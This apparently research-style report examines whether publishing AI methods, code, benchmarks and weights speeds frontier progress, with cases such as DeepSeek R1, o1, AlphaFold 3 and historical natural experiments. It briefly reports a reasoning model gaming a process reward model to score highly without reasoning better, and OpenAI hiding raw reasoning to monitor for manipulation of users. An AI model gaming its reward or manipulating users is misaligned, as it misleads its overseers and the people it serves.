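General-purpose software reaches many more developers than the training code for a single model. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. PyTorch, a library that Facebook's researchers released, does this automatically for almost any network a user describes, and runs the calculations on the user's chips. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in 2020.

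FlashAttention, one of the academic methods in Barnett's catalogue, is a narrower tool. For a long text, attention produces a huge table of scores. A simple program writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back, so the chip spends much of its time moving numbers instead of calculating. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit in the chip's faster internal memory and never stores all of it. The output is the same apart from rounding.

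A frontier developer could write its own substitutes for such tools, though this would take some of its engineers' time. Google's researchers rely largely on JAX, a library the company built and also released. Common software also makes outsiders' ideas quicker to test. A laboratory that uses PyTorch can often run an outsider's code for a new method within a day or so, while one with an entirely private system has to rewrite the code first. This helps a leader at least as much as a follower, since the leader has more chips to run tests on. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time it saves.

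Companies that sell chips have a commercial reason to release software. In August 2019 NVIDIA trained Megatron, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's GPT-2. It released the code, which splits the training of a large model across many NVIDIA graphics chips, but did not release the model's weights. Shevlane explains that code for training a large model has to suit a particular type of hardware, so researchers who start from code written for NVIDIA's chips will find it easier to keep using them. NVIDIA's head of research has described the company's AI work as a way to drive demand for its products.

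Google had the same incentive. It gave free time on its AI chips, called TPUs, to students trying to replicate GPT-2. Two students at Brown University used $500,000 worth of computation, most of it wasted, according to one of them. He told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing how much easier it was to train large models on TPUs. Google's advantage lasted until NVIDIA published its code. He said a high-school student with that code and enough money could train such a model.

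Releasing Megatron's weights would have done less for NVIDIA's sales and might have hurt them, because somebody with a finished model has less need for chips to train one. NVIDIA may also have worried about bad publicity, since OpenAI had recently warned that people could misuse GPT-2. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA held back the weights because of this worry, but the employee was describing another company's motives, so the commercial explanation has better support.

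NVIDIA now releases weights as well. The analyst firm RedMonk thinks the company's Nemotron models are meant to increase hardware sales, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. NVIDIA's market has probably changed more than its interests have. So many people now use language models that running them takes huge numbers of chips, and a free model can create demand for chips.

NVIDIA's Megatron code also helped EleutherAI, which built its training program on it. Cottier thinks GPT-3's code would have saved EleutherAI two months, which would be in addition to whatever time it had already saved by using Megatron.

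### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers who release one save others the work of writing and checking the tasks, and give them a quick way to tell whether a change to a model has helped. Developers trying to replicate a model also need benchmarks to tell when they have matched it. Meta could call OPT-175B comparable to GPT-3 because both had been tested on 14 of the same benchmarks, and OPT-175B was only about 2 percent less accurate on average.

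Frontier developers use public benchmarks too, including some that universities write. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Many leading developers pay for private tests of the same skill, but a public test also lets them see how their rivals are doing.

Developers try many variations of a model and keep those that score higher on a benchmark, which they call hillclimbing. This makes the model better at real work if the benchmark's tasks resemble that work, but otherwise the developer mostly learns how to pass the test. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, whose weights aren't released, and considers it plausible that developers of open-weight models hillclimb harder on public benchmarks. Some of the progress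 that public benchmarks appear to have caused may therefore disappear on a test the developer has not seen.

### Finished models

Soon after OPT-175B, the research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download without applying. Cottier calculated that somebody with the weights could run one copy of BLOOM for a day and produce 150 million English words for about $240 in computing. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface cost about $4,000. Getting BLOOM running still took some skill, and Cottier thought one very good computer science graduate could do it in three months.

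Cottier expected OPT-175B and BLOOM to help people apply language models but not to help anyone build the next frontier model. He guessed that better performance on particular tasks would come half a month sooner because of them, with an interval of zero to two months, and that they would at least double the amount of research on such models. More people could experiment with prompts or train the models further for specific purposes. Even this effect was small because researchers could already study GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface and similar models with public weights came out within months.

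He expected no significant effect at the frontier, partly because the leading developers already had better models. He also expected further progress to come mostly from training on more data with more chips, which requires money and engineering skill. Studying how an older model behaves doesn't help much with either.

Open-weight models now arrive months after comparable closed models instead of years, and post-training has become a major source of progress. Much of the public research on reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 uses open-weight models, because the method needs a capable model to begin with. If a model never produces a right answer, it gets no reward and training can't improve it. In 2022 a university group would have had to pre-train a capable model itself. Now it can download one and spend its whole budget on testing different rewards or training procedures. Most closed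 models are no substitute, because their interfaces give users little or no control over how the weights change.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, needs weights too. Researchers record the intermediate numbers a model produces while processing text, change some of them and see how the output changes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own team's work, require access to the weights.

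Cottier's division between applying a model and building the next one therefore no longer works well. If an academic group develops a better reinforcement learning procedure on a downloaded model, for example, a frontier developer could use that procedure.

It is much harder to tell whether frontier models have improved sooner as a result, because leading developers disclose little about their post-training and have their own researchers working on the same problems with far more chips. Cottier may still be right that the effect on leaders is small. The effect on followers is easier to see. When DeepSeek released R1, for instance, other developers could adapt a working reasoning model instead of training one.

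Many people who are allowed to download the largest models can't run them. According to Tom's Hardware, the weights of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it to users. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Academic groups often have to use models this small, so much of their research uses models further behind the frontier than the best open-weight ones.

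### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

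A stricter standard, requiring the open model to have the higher central score, increases the lag to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

Mozilla also measured general ability and found a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

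AISI, which measured only cyber capabilities, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few such networks.

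AISI warns against applying its figures to other capabilities. It also says the figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate based on Epoch AI's cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag also varies among skills outside cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

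Whether the lag is shrinking depends on how it is measured. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026), a post on an AI company's blog, showed that the lag on one popular index had been falling since mid-2024 and would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend continued, though he didn't believe it would. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

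In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to using a single set of benchmarks for the whole history of models, because old tests become too easy to separate the best models and new ones are too hard for the early models.

The published figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI adds that its index leaves out closed models that developers have finished but not released. However, the figures could be too high because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as the developer would.

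A lag measures how long a closed developer had a capability before an open-weight model offered something similar. It is useful for planning, and AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before a capability is available without the developer's safeguards. But it is weak evidence about what publication contributed. Suppose one follower copies everything it can from the leader's papers, another does all its own research with fewer chips, and both end up four months behind. Withholding the leader's papers would slow only the first follower.

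Changes in the lag are just as ambiguous. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 then followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, by only four months, although it did not fully catch up. Better published methods might explain the faster response, but followers had also gained skill and chips since GPT-4. Business decisions affect the lag too. @IT reports a RedMonk analysis which finds that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Meta took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and a delay like that adds about three months to the lag even when developers are equally capable.

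Differences between skills can offer clues about the cause. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, even though it comes much closer to them on general indexes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. The student model could learn common skills well but miss rarer ones that the teacher's answers seldom demonstrate. However, hillclimbing on popular benchmarks or a shortage of good cyber training data would produce much the same pattern. Outsiders would need to see the model's training data to tell these explanations apart, and developers seldom release that even when they release the weights.

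## Would the same results have been found anyway?

The replaceability argument for publishing is that if another team would soon publish the same result, a researcher who withholds it loses the credit and delays progress by only a few months.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, reported around the time of GPT-2 that there seemed to be some consensus among safety researchers that the same results would have been found anyway. He thought the best version of the argument was that someone else would probably do the same work within about six months, and he mostly agreed. He had avoided some ambitious projects because he worried about speeding up AI, and he always saw another team do the work soon afterwards. But he also suspected motivated reasoning, because researchers who want to continue their projects have a reason to believe that the projects make no difference.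 As far as he knew, nobody had studied the question systematically, and he suggested that one to four people spend up to two years on it.

Krueger's experience is weak evidence because a researcher is reminded of an abandoned idea when somebody else publishes it, and can easily forget the ones nobody took up. The argument also assumes that the second team would publish. If that team kept the method private, other developers would still have to wait.

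### Simultaneous discoveries and neglected ideas

Machine-learning teams sometimes find the same thing at almost the same time. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate new examples from the compressed form. Danilo Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind posted essentially the same method in January 2014. Without the first paper, other researchers would have had the method about a month later.

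Other ideas go almost unused for years. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into data step by step. Few people built on it until 2020, when Jonathan Ho and colleagues used it to generate high-quality images, and diffusion became the standard method for image generators. The gap suggests that there aren't always several teams about to find each good idea, because one of them would probably have done Ho's work sooner. Still, withholding the 2015 paper might not have delayed the field by five years, because Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method in 2019 from a different starting point.

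Some neglected ideas needed better hardware to work well. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but these networks became the dominant method in computer vision only after 2012, when researchers had fast graphics chips and a very large collection of labelled photographs. Publishing the idea a year earlier or later would have made little difference to when computers could recognise objects in photographs.

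Counting such cases doesn't give a reliable rate of rediscovery. Two papers on the same method are easy to spot, while an idea that nobody else would have found leaves no second paper, so the count tends to overstate the rate. But it also misses some rediscoveries, because a team that learns it has lost a race often drops the project without publishing. A better test is a case in which one developer announced a result but kept the method secret, and rivals tried to match it.

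### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Rivals could learn a good deal from the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long series of steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The results kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview 45 percent, and the full o1 74 percent. OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought, which showed the model trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again.

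The announcement left out which algorithm OpenAI used, what it rewarded the model for and which problems it trained the model on. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full reasoning, including "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor it, unedited, for signs that the model was manipulating users.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In their first experiment, called R1-Zero, its researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and runs the model's code for a programming problem on tests. A second reward encouraged the model to mark off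 its reasoning from its answer.

The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares them with one another. An answer's "advantage" is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose the model writes eight answers and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. If all eight answers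 are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. This saves memory, but developers often have to generate far more answers per problem, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

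During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and mixed several languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
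2. They applied the same reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model solve many problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

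R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2 percent for the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek measured R1's score itself and took o1's from OpenAI's reports. The reinforcement learning was cheap by industry standards. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

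DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to get high scores without reasoning better. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore moves in Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the search tended to get stuck. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still make these approaches work. Even so, a laboratory deciding how to imitate o1 could save months by learning that a much simpler method was enough.

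### What was public before o1

Most of the method was public before OpenAI announced o1-preview. STaR, from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and trains the model on them. *SmolTulu* (2024) lists two later methods of the same kind, TRICE from 2023 and VinePPO from 2024. DeepSeek itself had introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. In that paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

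*Tulu 3*, published in November 2024, after o1-preview but before R1, presented reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method replaces the usual learned reward model with a program that checks the answer, which is also the central choice in R1-Zero. *Tulu 3* describes the method as a simplified form of existing ones.

So a well-read researcher in the summer of 2024 could have named nearly every ingredient, but the published gains were modest and gave little reason to expect such a large effect. OpenAI's announcement showed that reinforcement learning on a strong model, at a large enough scale, could multiply the model's score on hard mathematics. That gave other laboratories a reason to spend money on methods they already knew.

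Several laboratories then developed similar reasoning models at about the same time. Alibaba released the weights of one, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. In DeepSeek's tests it solved 50 percent of the 2024 AIME, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1-preview, though it scored much lower than o1-preview on a test of graduate-level science. Two days after DeepSeek released R1, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, described how Moonshot AI had trained a reasoning model that scored 77.5 percent on the AIME. They also used no tree search or process rewards. They wrote in their abstract that "prior published work has not produced competitive results". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that month that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

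This is good evidence that the R1 paper was replaceable. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, other developers could have read Moonshot's account of a similar method the same week. It is weaker evidence that o1 was replaceable, because all these teams had seen OpenAI's announcement before they finished. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics and might have reached R1 without the announcement, but nobody can tell how much later. OpenAI's secrecy about the method seems to have given it a lead of about four months.

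### How quickly others reproduced R1

Jiayi Pan and colleagues released TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1-Zero, before the end of January 2025. By 28 January, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was trying to recreate the whole of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). Hugging Face had to do this because DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training data or detailed settings. The project's page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), dates the first working parts of its training program to 2 February.

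*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the reproductions that had appeared by May. The best-documented ones matched the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and released. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent. The AM project reached 72.7 percent with a model of the same size, and Light-R1 reached 73.0. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects, Light-R1 and LIMO, explicitly reported checking properly that the test questions were not in the training data, so some of the other scores may be too high.

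AM and Light-R1 trained their models on reasoning that R1 had written, rather than rediscovering R1's abilities from the paper. They could generate this reasoning because DeepSeek had released the weights. When DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, without R1's outputs, the model reached only 47 percent. The weights were therefore much more useful to small developers than the recipe. They were also harder to replace, because Moonshot did not release the weights of its model. Alibaba released a stronger version of QwQ in March, so without R1, developers might have waited around six weeks for a comparable open model, or longer if Alibaba had learned from the R1 paper.

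The recipe spread to other kinds of problem. By March 2025 a project called SWE-RL had applied GRPO to repairing software, rewarding the model for repairs that resembled the correct one. Its model solved 41 percent of a standard set of real programming problems, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another." That may overstate R1's influence, since without it many of the same researchers would probably have started from Tulu 3 or Moonshot's paper.

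### AlphaFold 3

OpenAI hid its method and sold access to the model. By contrast, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the method behind AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, in enough detail for experts to rebuild it, but withheld the code and weights. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Scientists could use it through a website, which limited daily predictions and the choice of small molecules and barred commercial use. After many scientists protested in an open letter, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

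Others rebuilt the model before or shortly after that deadline. Baidu published HelixFold3 in August 2024, and an American start-up, Chai Discovery, released Chai-1 in September with the weights and the code for running it. DeepMind released its own code on 11 November and offered academics the weights on request. Within about a week, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, including the code for training it, under a licence that permits commercial use. Withholding the code and weights thus delayed a comparable open model by four to six months.

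The developers of these models had a lot of help from the AlphaFold 2 code, which DeepMind had published in 2021, and from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the experimental structures that all such models learn from. The case shows how long it takes to rebuild a model from a good description, but not how long other researchers would have taken to design AlphaFold 3 if DeepMind had published nothing.

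Other developers matched o1 in about four months and AlphaFold 3 in four to six, even though only AlphaFold 3's developers had explained their method. The similarity is probably a coincidence. Reasoning models attracted far more money and many more engineers than protein models did, which could make up for the lack of an explanation of o1's method.

### How methods spread without publication

A developer that publishes nothing still gradually loses its secrets. Researchers who change employers take what they remember with them, including which approaches failed, although contracts and the law limit what they may share. A few conversations with someone who has trained a reasoning model could save another laboratory the time it would otherwise waste on tree search.

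Products reveal less about the method than papers do, but every competitor can examine them at once. Anyone who used o1-preview could confirm that it solved problems earlier models could not, and see that it took longer to answer.

Developers can also distil a rival's model from its outputs without knowing how the rival trained it, and outsiders find this hard to prove. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which include AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't used OpenAI's examples. He thought the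 reproductions showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need them. In 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026).

These channels help some developers more than others. A well-funded competitor can hire a rival's staff, while a university group usually has to wait for a paper.

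### How many months is a method worth?

A method's efficiency gain can be expressed as an amount of time. Suppose that each year frontier developers use five times as much computation and better methods make each unit of computation three times as productive. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. These inputs are illustrative, although the threefold gain is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of progress in methods.

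Now suppose someone publishes a method that gives the same performance for 1.2 times less computation. Every developer that adopts it gains at once what it would otherwise have gained by waiting m months, where 15^(m/12) = 1.2. Solving for m gives

m = 12 × ln(1.2) / ln(15) ≈ 0.8 months.

The answer depends much more on the size of the method than on the growth rate:

| Saving in computation | Effective compute grows 6-fold a year (3× compute, 2× methods) | 15-fold (5× compute, 3× methods) | 30-fold (5× compute, 6× methods) |
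|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 0.3 months | 0.2 months | 0.2 months |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.7 times | 8.8 months | 5.8 months | 4.6 months |

The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the Chinchilla scaling law. The same method saves less time when progress is faster, because developers would have reached the same point sooner by other means.

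A method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.2 is a major contribution. If all methods together improve efficiency threefold a year, six such methods account for the whole year's progress. If a thousand papers contributed equally instead, each would bring progress forward by about nine hours. Real contributions are much less equal, so most papers bring progress forward by less than that, and a few by weeks or months.

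The lead in these figures is temporary. Suppose another team would otherwise have published the method six months later. For those six months, developers are 0.8 months ahead of where they would have been. After that, the direct gain disappears, because they would have had the method anyway.

A publication can save no more time than others would have taken to rediscover its result, a limit that matters mainly for large methods. At 15-fold annual growth, the tenfold gain estimated earlier for the first reasoning models on some benchmarks would be worth about ten months. But Moonshot described a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek, so a laboratory that could have worked from either paper gained only days from having DeepSeek's.

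Something can remain after the method would have been found anyway, because other researchers have started building on it earlier. Let f be the share of later progress in methods that depends on this one, after subtracting what the same researchers would have achieved on other projects, and let T be the number of months by which publication brought the method forward. Follow-on work then stays T months ahead, and the lasting gain is

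T × f × ln(3) / ln(15) ≈ 0.4 × T × f months.

If T is six months and f is 5 percent, the lasting gain is about 0.12 months, or less than four days. If f is 1 percent, the gain is less than a day. But if nobody else would have found the method for 18 months and a fifth of later progress depends on it, the lasting gain is about a month and a half, nearly twice the temporary lead from a method worth a factor of 1.2.

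Nobody has measured f, and it may shrink with time. If the follow-on ideas eventually run out, developers who started later would catch up and the lasting gain would fall to zero. The calculation also assumes that every developer adopts the method immediately and that it saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Developers may wait until their next large training run, which would make the gain smaller. A method like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run, could bring a much larger gain than its first tests suggest.

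## What happened in other fields when results were opened or closed?

How long a published method keeps AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been depends on how much later research builds on it. Nobody has measured this in machine learning, where a new paper usually reaches every developer on the same day, leaving no comparable group without it. In other fields, a war, a law or a contract has sometimes kept a result from some researchers but not others. Economists use these episodes as natural experiments to measure follow-on work, which is the research and products that build on an earlier result.

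### Genes and mice

The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, posted genes on an open website within 24 hours of sequencing them. Celera, a private company, started its own sequencing in 1999 and disclosed a draft in 2001 that included genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Celera controlled these genes by contract until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. Academics could view the data and publish research based on it, but they could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the data would be free within two years.

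Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Her simplest comparison is between 1,682 Celera genes and 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001:

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Gap after allowing for earlier research, as a share of the average gene's outcome |
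|---|---|---|---|
| Papers since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The first two columns exaggerate the effect of Celera's control, because the public project had prioritized genes already known to matter in disease. The last column takes account of how many papers scientists had published about each gene before 2001.

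Williams also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict its group. Scientists soon published as many papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one, but they did not make up for the earlier shortfall. Genes in the later group remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through the end of the data. Williams could not reject the hypothesis that an extra year of Celera's control led to the permanent loss of a year of research. The evidence for a lasting loss is fairly weak, since the gap between the groups was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two years.

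The study also does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition from the company, which expected to make money by restricting its data, may have got the genome sequenced sooner. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, a change many observers credit to the competition.

Restrictions on engineered mice, by contrast, loosened. DuPont held patents covering Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can delete a gene from a chosen tissue, and OncoMice, which develop cancer. Its terms gave it a claim on discoveries that scientists made with the mice. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, persuaded DuPont to let academics use both kinds free of charge and without such claims.

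*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the agreements drew in new researchers and led to more varied research. The figures here come from an earlier draft (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008), which tracks citations to 2,223 papers that each introduced at least one new mouse. About a tenth of the papers concerned mice covered by the agreements. The comparison group was mice whose patent the owner did not enforce and mice with natural mutations, which nobody had patented. Papers on the newly opened mice gained 21 percent more citations a year relative to the comparison group. The increase was 15 percent up to 2003 and 32 percent from 2004 to 2006, which suggests that the first new studies prompted others.

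Most of the additional citations came from people who had not used the mouse before. Citations from papers with a keyword new to research on that mouse rose by 25 percent, while citations from other papers showed no significant change.

The draft also separates access from legal risk. Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were hard to get. OncoMice were available, but a scientist who found something commercially useful might have faced a claim from DuPont. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice from basic research journals rose by 78 percent, and citations to OncoMice from more applied journals rose by 56 percent. With only 52 Cre-lox mice and 160 OncoMice in the sample, these figures are less reliable than the overall one. But the pattern makes sense, since people who could not get a tool before would begin exploring its uses, and people who already had it would become more willing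 to develop applications. Releasing a model's weights for the first time is more like the Cre-lox agreement, and relaxing the licence on weights that people have already downloaded is more like the OncoMouse one.

### Losing access to a whole literature

A scientist who couldn't use a Celera gene could still read everything else that other geneticists published, but the First World War cut scientists off from much more research. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, and conferences were cancelled or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects on science in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. In their own summary of the research, they date the separation from 1914 to 1926.

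The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from home. It seems more likely that scientists had not seen the new papers than that they refused to cite them, because they kept citing enemy papers from before the war as often as they would have otherwise.

To measure the effect on output, the economists compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, which led the world in biochemistry. Before the war, 32 percent of their citations to top research were to work from countries that would later be on the enemy side. American biologists relied more on American research. The estimates imply that biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30 percent relative to biologists'. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work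 that earned a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

A small amount of research seems to have mattered most. Dependence on the most-cited 1 percent of papers reduced output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3 percent. The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. They had more output to lose, but the result also fits absorptive capacity.

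War disrupts science in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested whether several of these explained their results. The results hold when they compare scientists in the same field, on the same side and in the same year, and when they leave out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. Scientists who depended on foreign research were also no more likely than others to die. However, Iaria and colleagues could not separate the effect of losing journals from the effect of losing personal contact. If AI developers stopped publishing, their researchers could still meet and change jobs, so they would probably lose less than the biochemists did.

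Patents come closer to isolating the effect of written disclosure. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered about 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, and it lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross compared inventions and areas of technology under these orders with others that were not. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. They also reduced follow-on invention and commercial use, and the affected firms moved their patenting into other areas, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy wasn't the only cause, because firms also had no patent protection for these inventions until the orders were lifted.

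A later change in American law affected publication but not ownership. Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the patent office kept an application confidential until it granted the patent. The Act made it publish most applications 18 months after filing, about two years earlier than before. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared American patents with patents on the same inventions in Europe, where the Act did not apply. After the change, the American patents received more citations, and sooner. Patents on nearly identical inventions overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies were repeating less work that others had already done. Companies in areas where patents had been slowest to appear also spent more on research. A delay one standard deviation longer before the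 Act was associated with a 4 percent increase in spending afterwards.

Of all these cases, the 1999 Act is the closest to a test of what happens when a result appears two years earlier and nothing else changes. The increase in research spending is modest compared with the 30 percent fall among biochemists. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect speeding up publication to have a smaller effect than cutting off access to a literature.

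### Sharing work before it is finished

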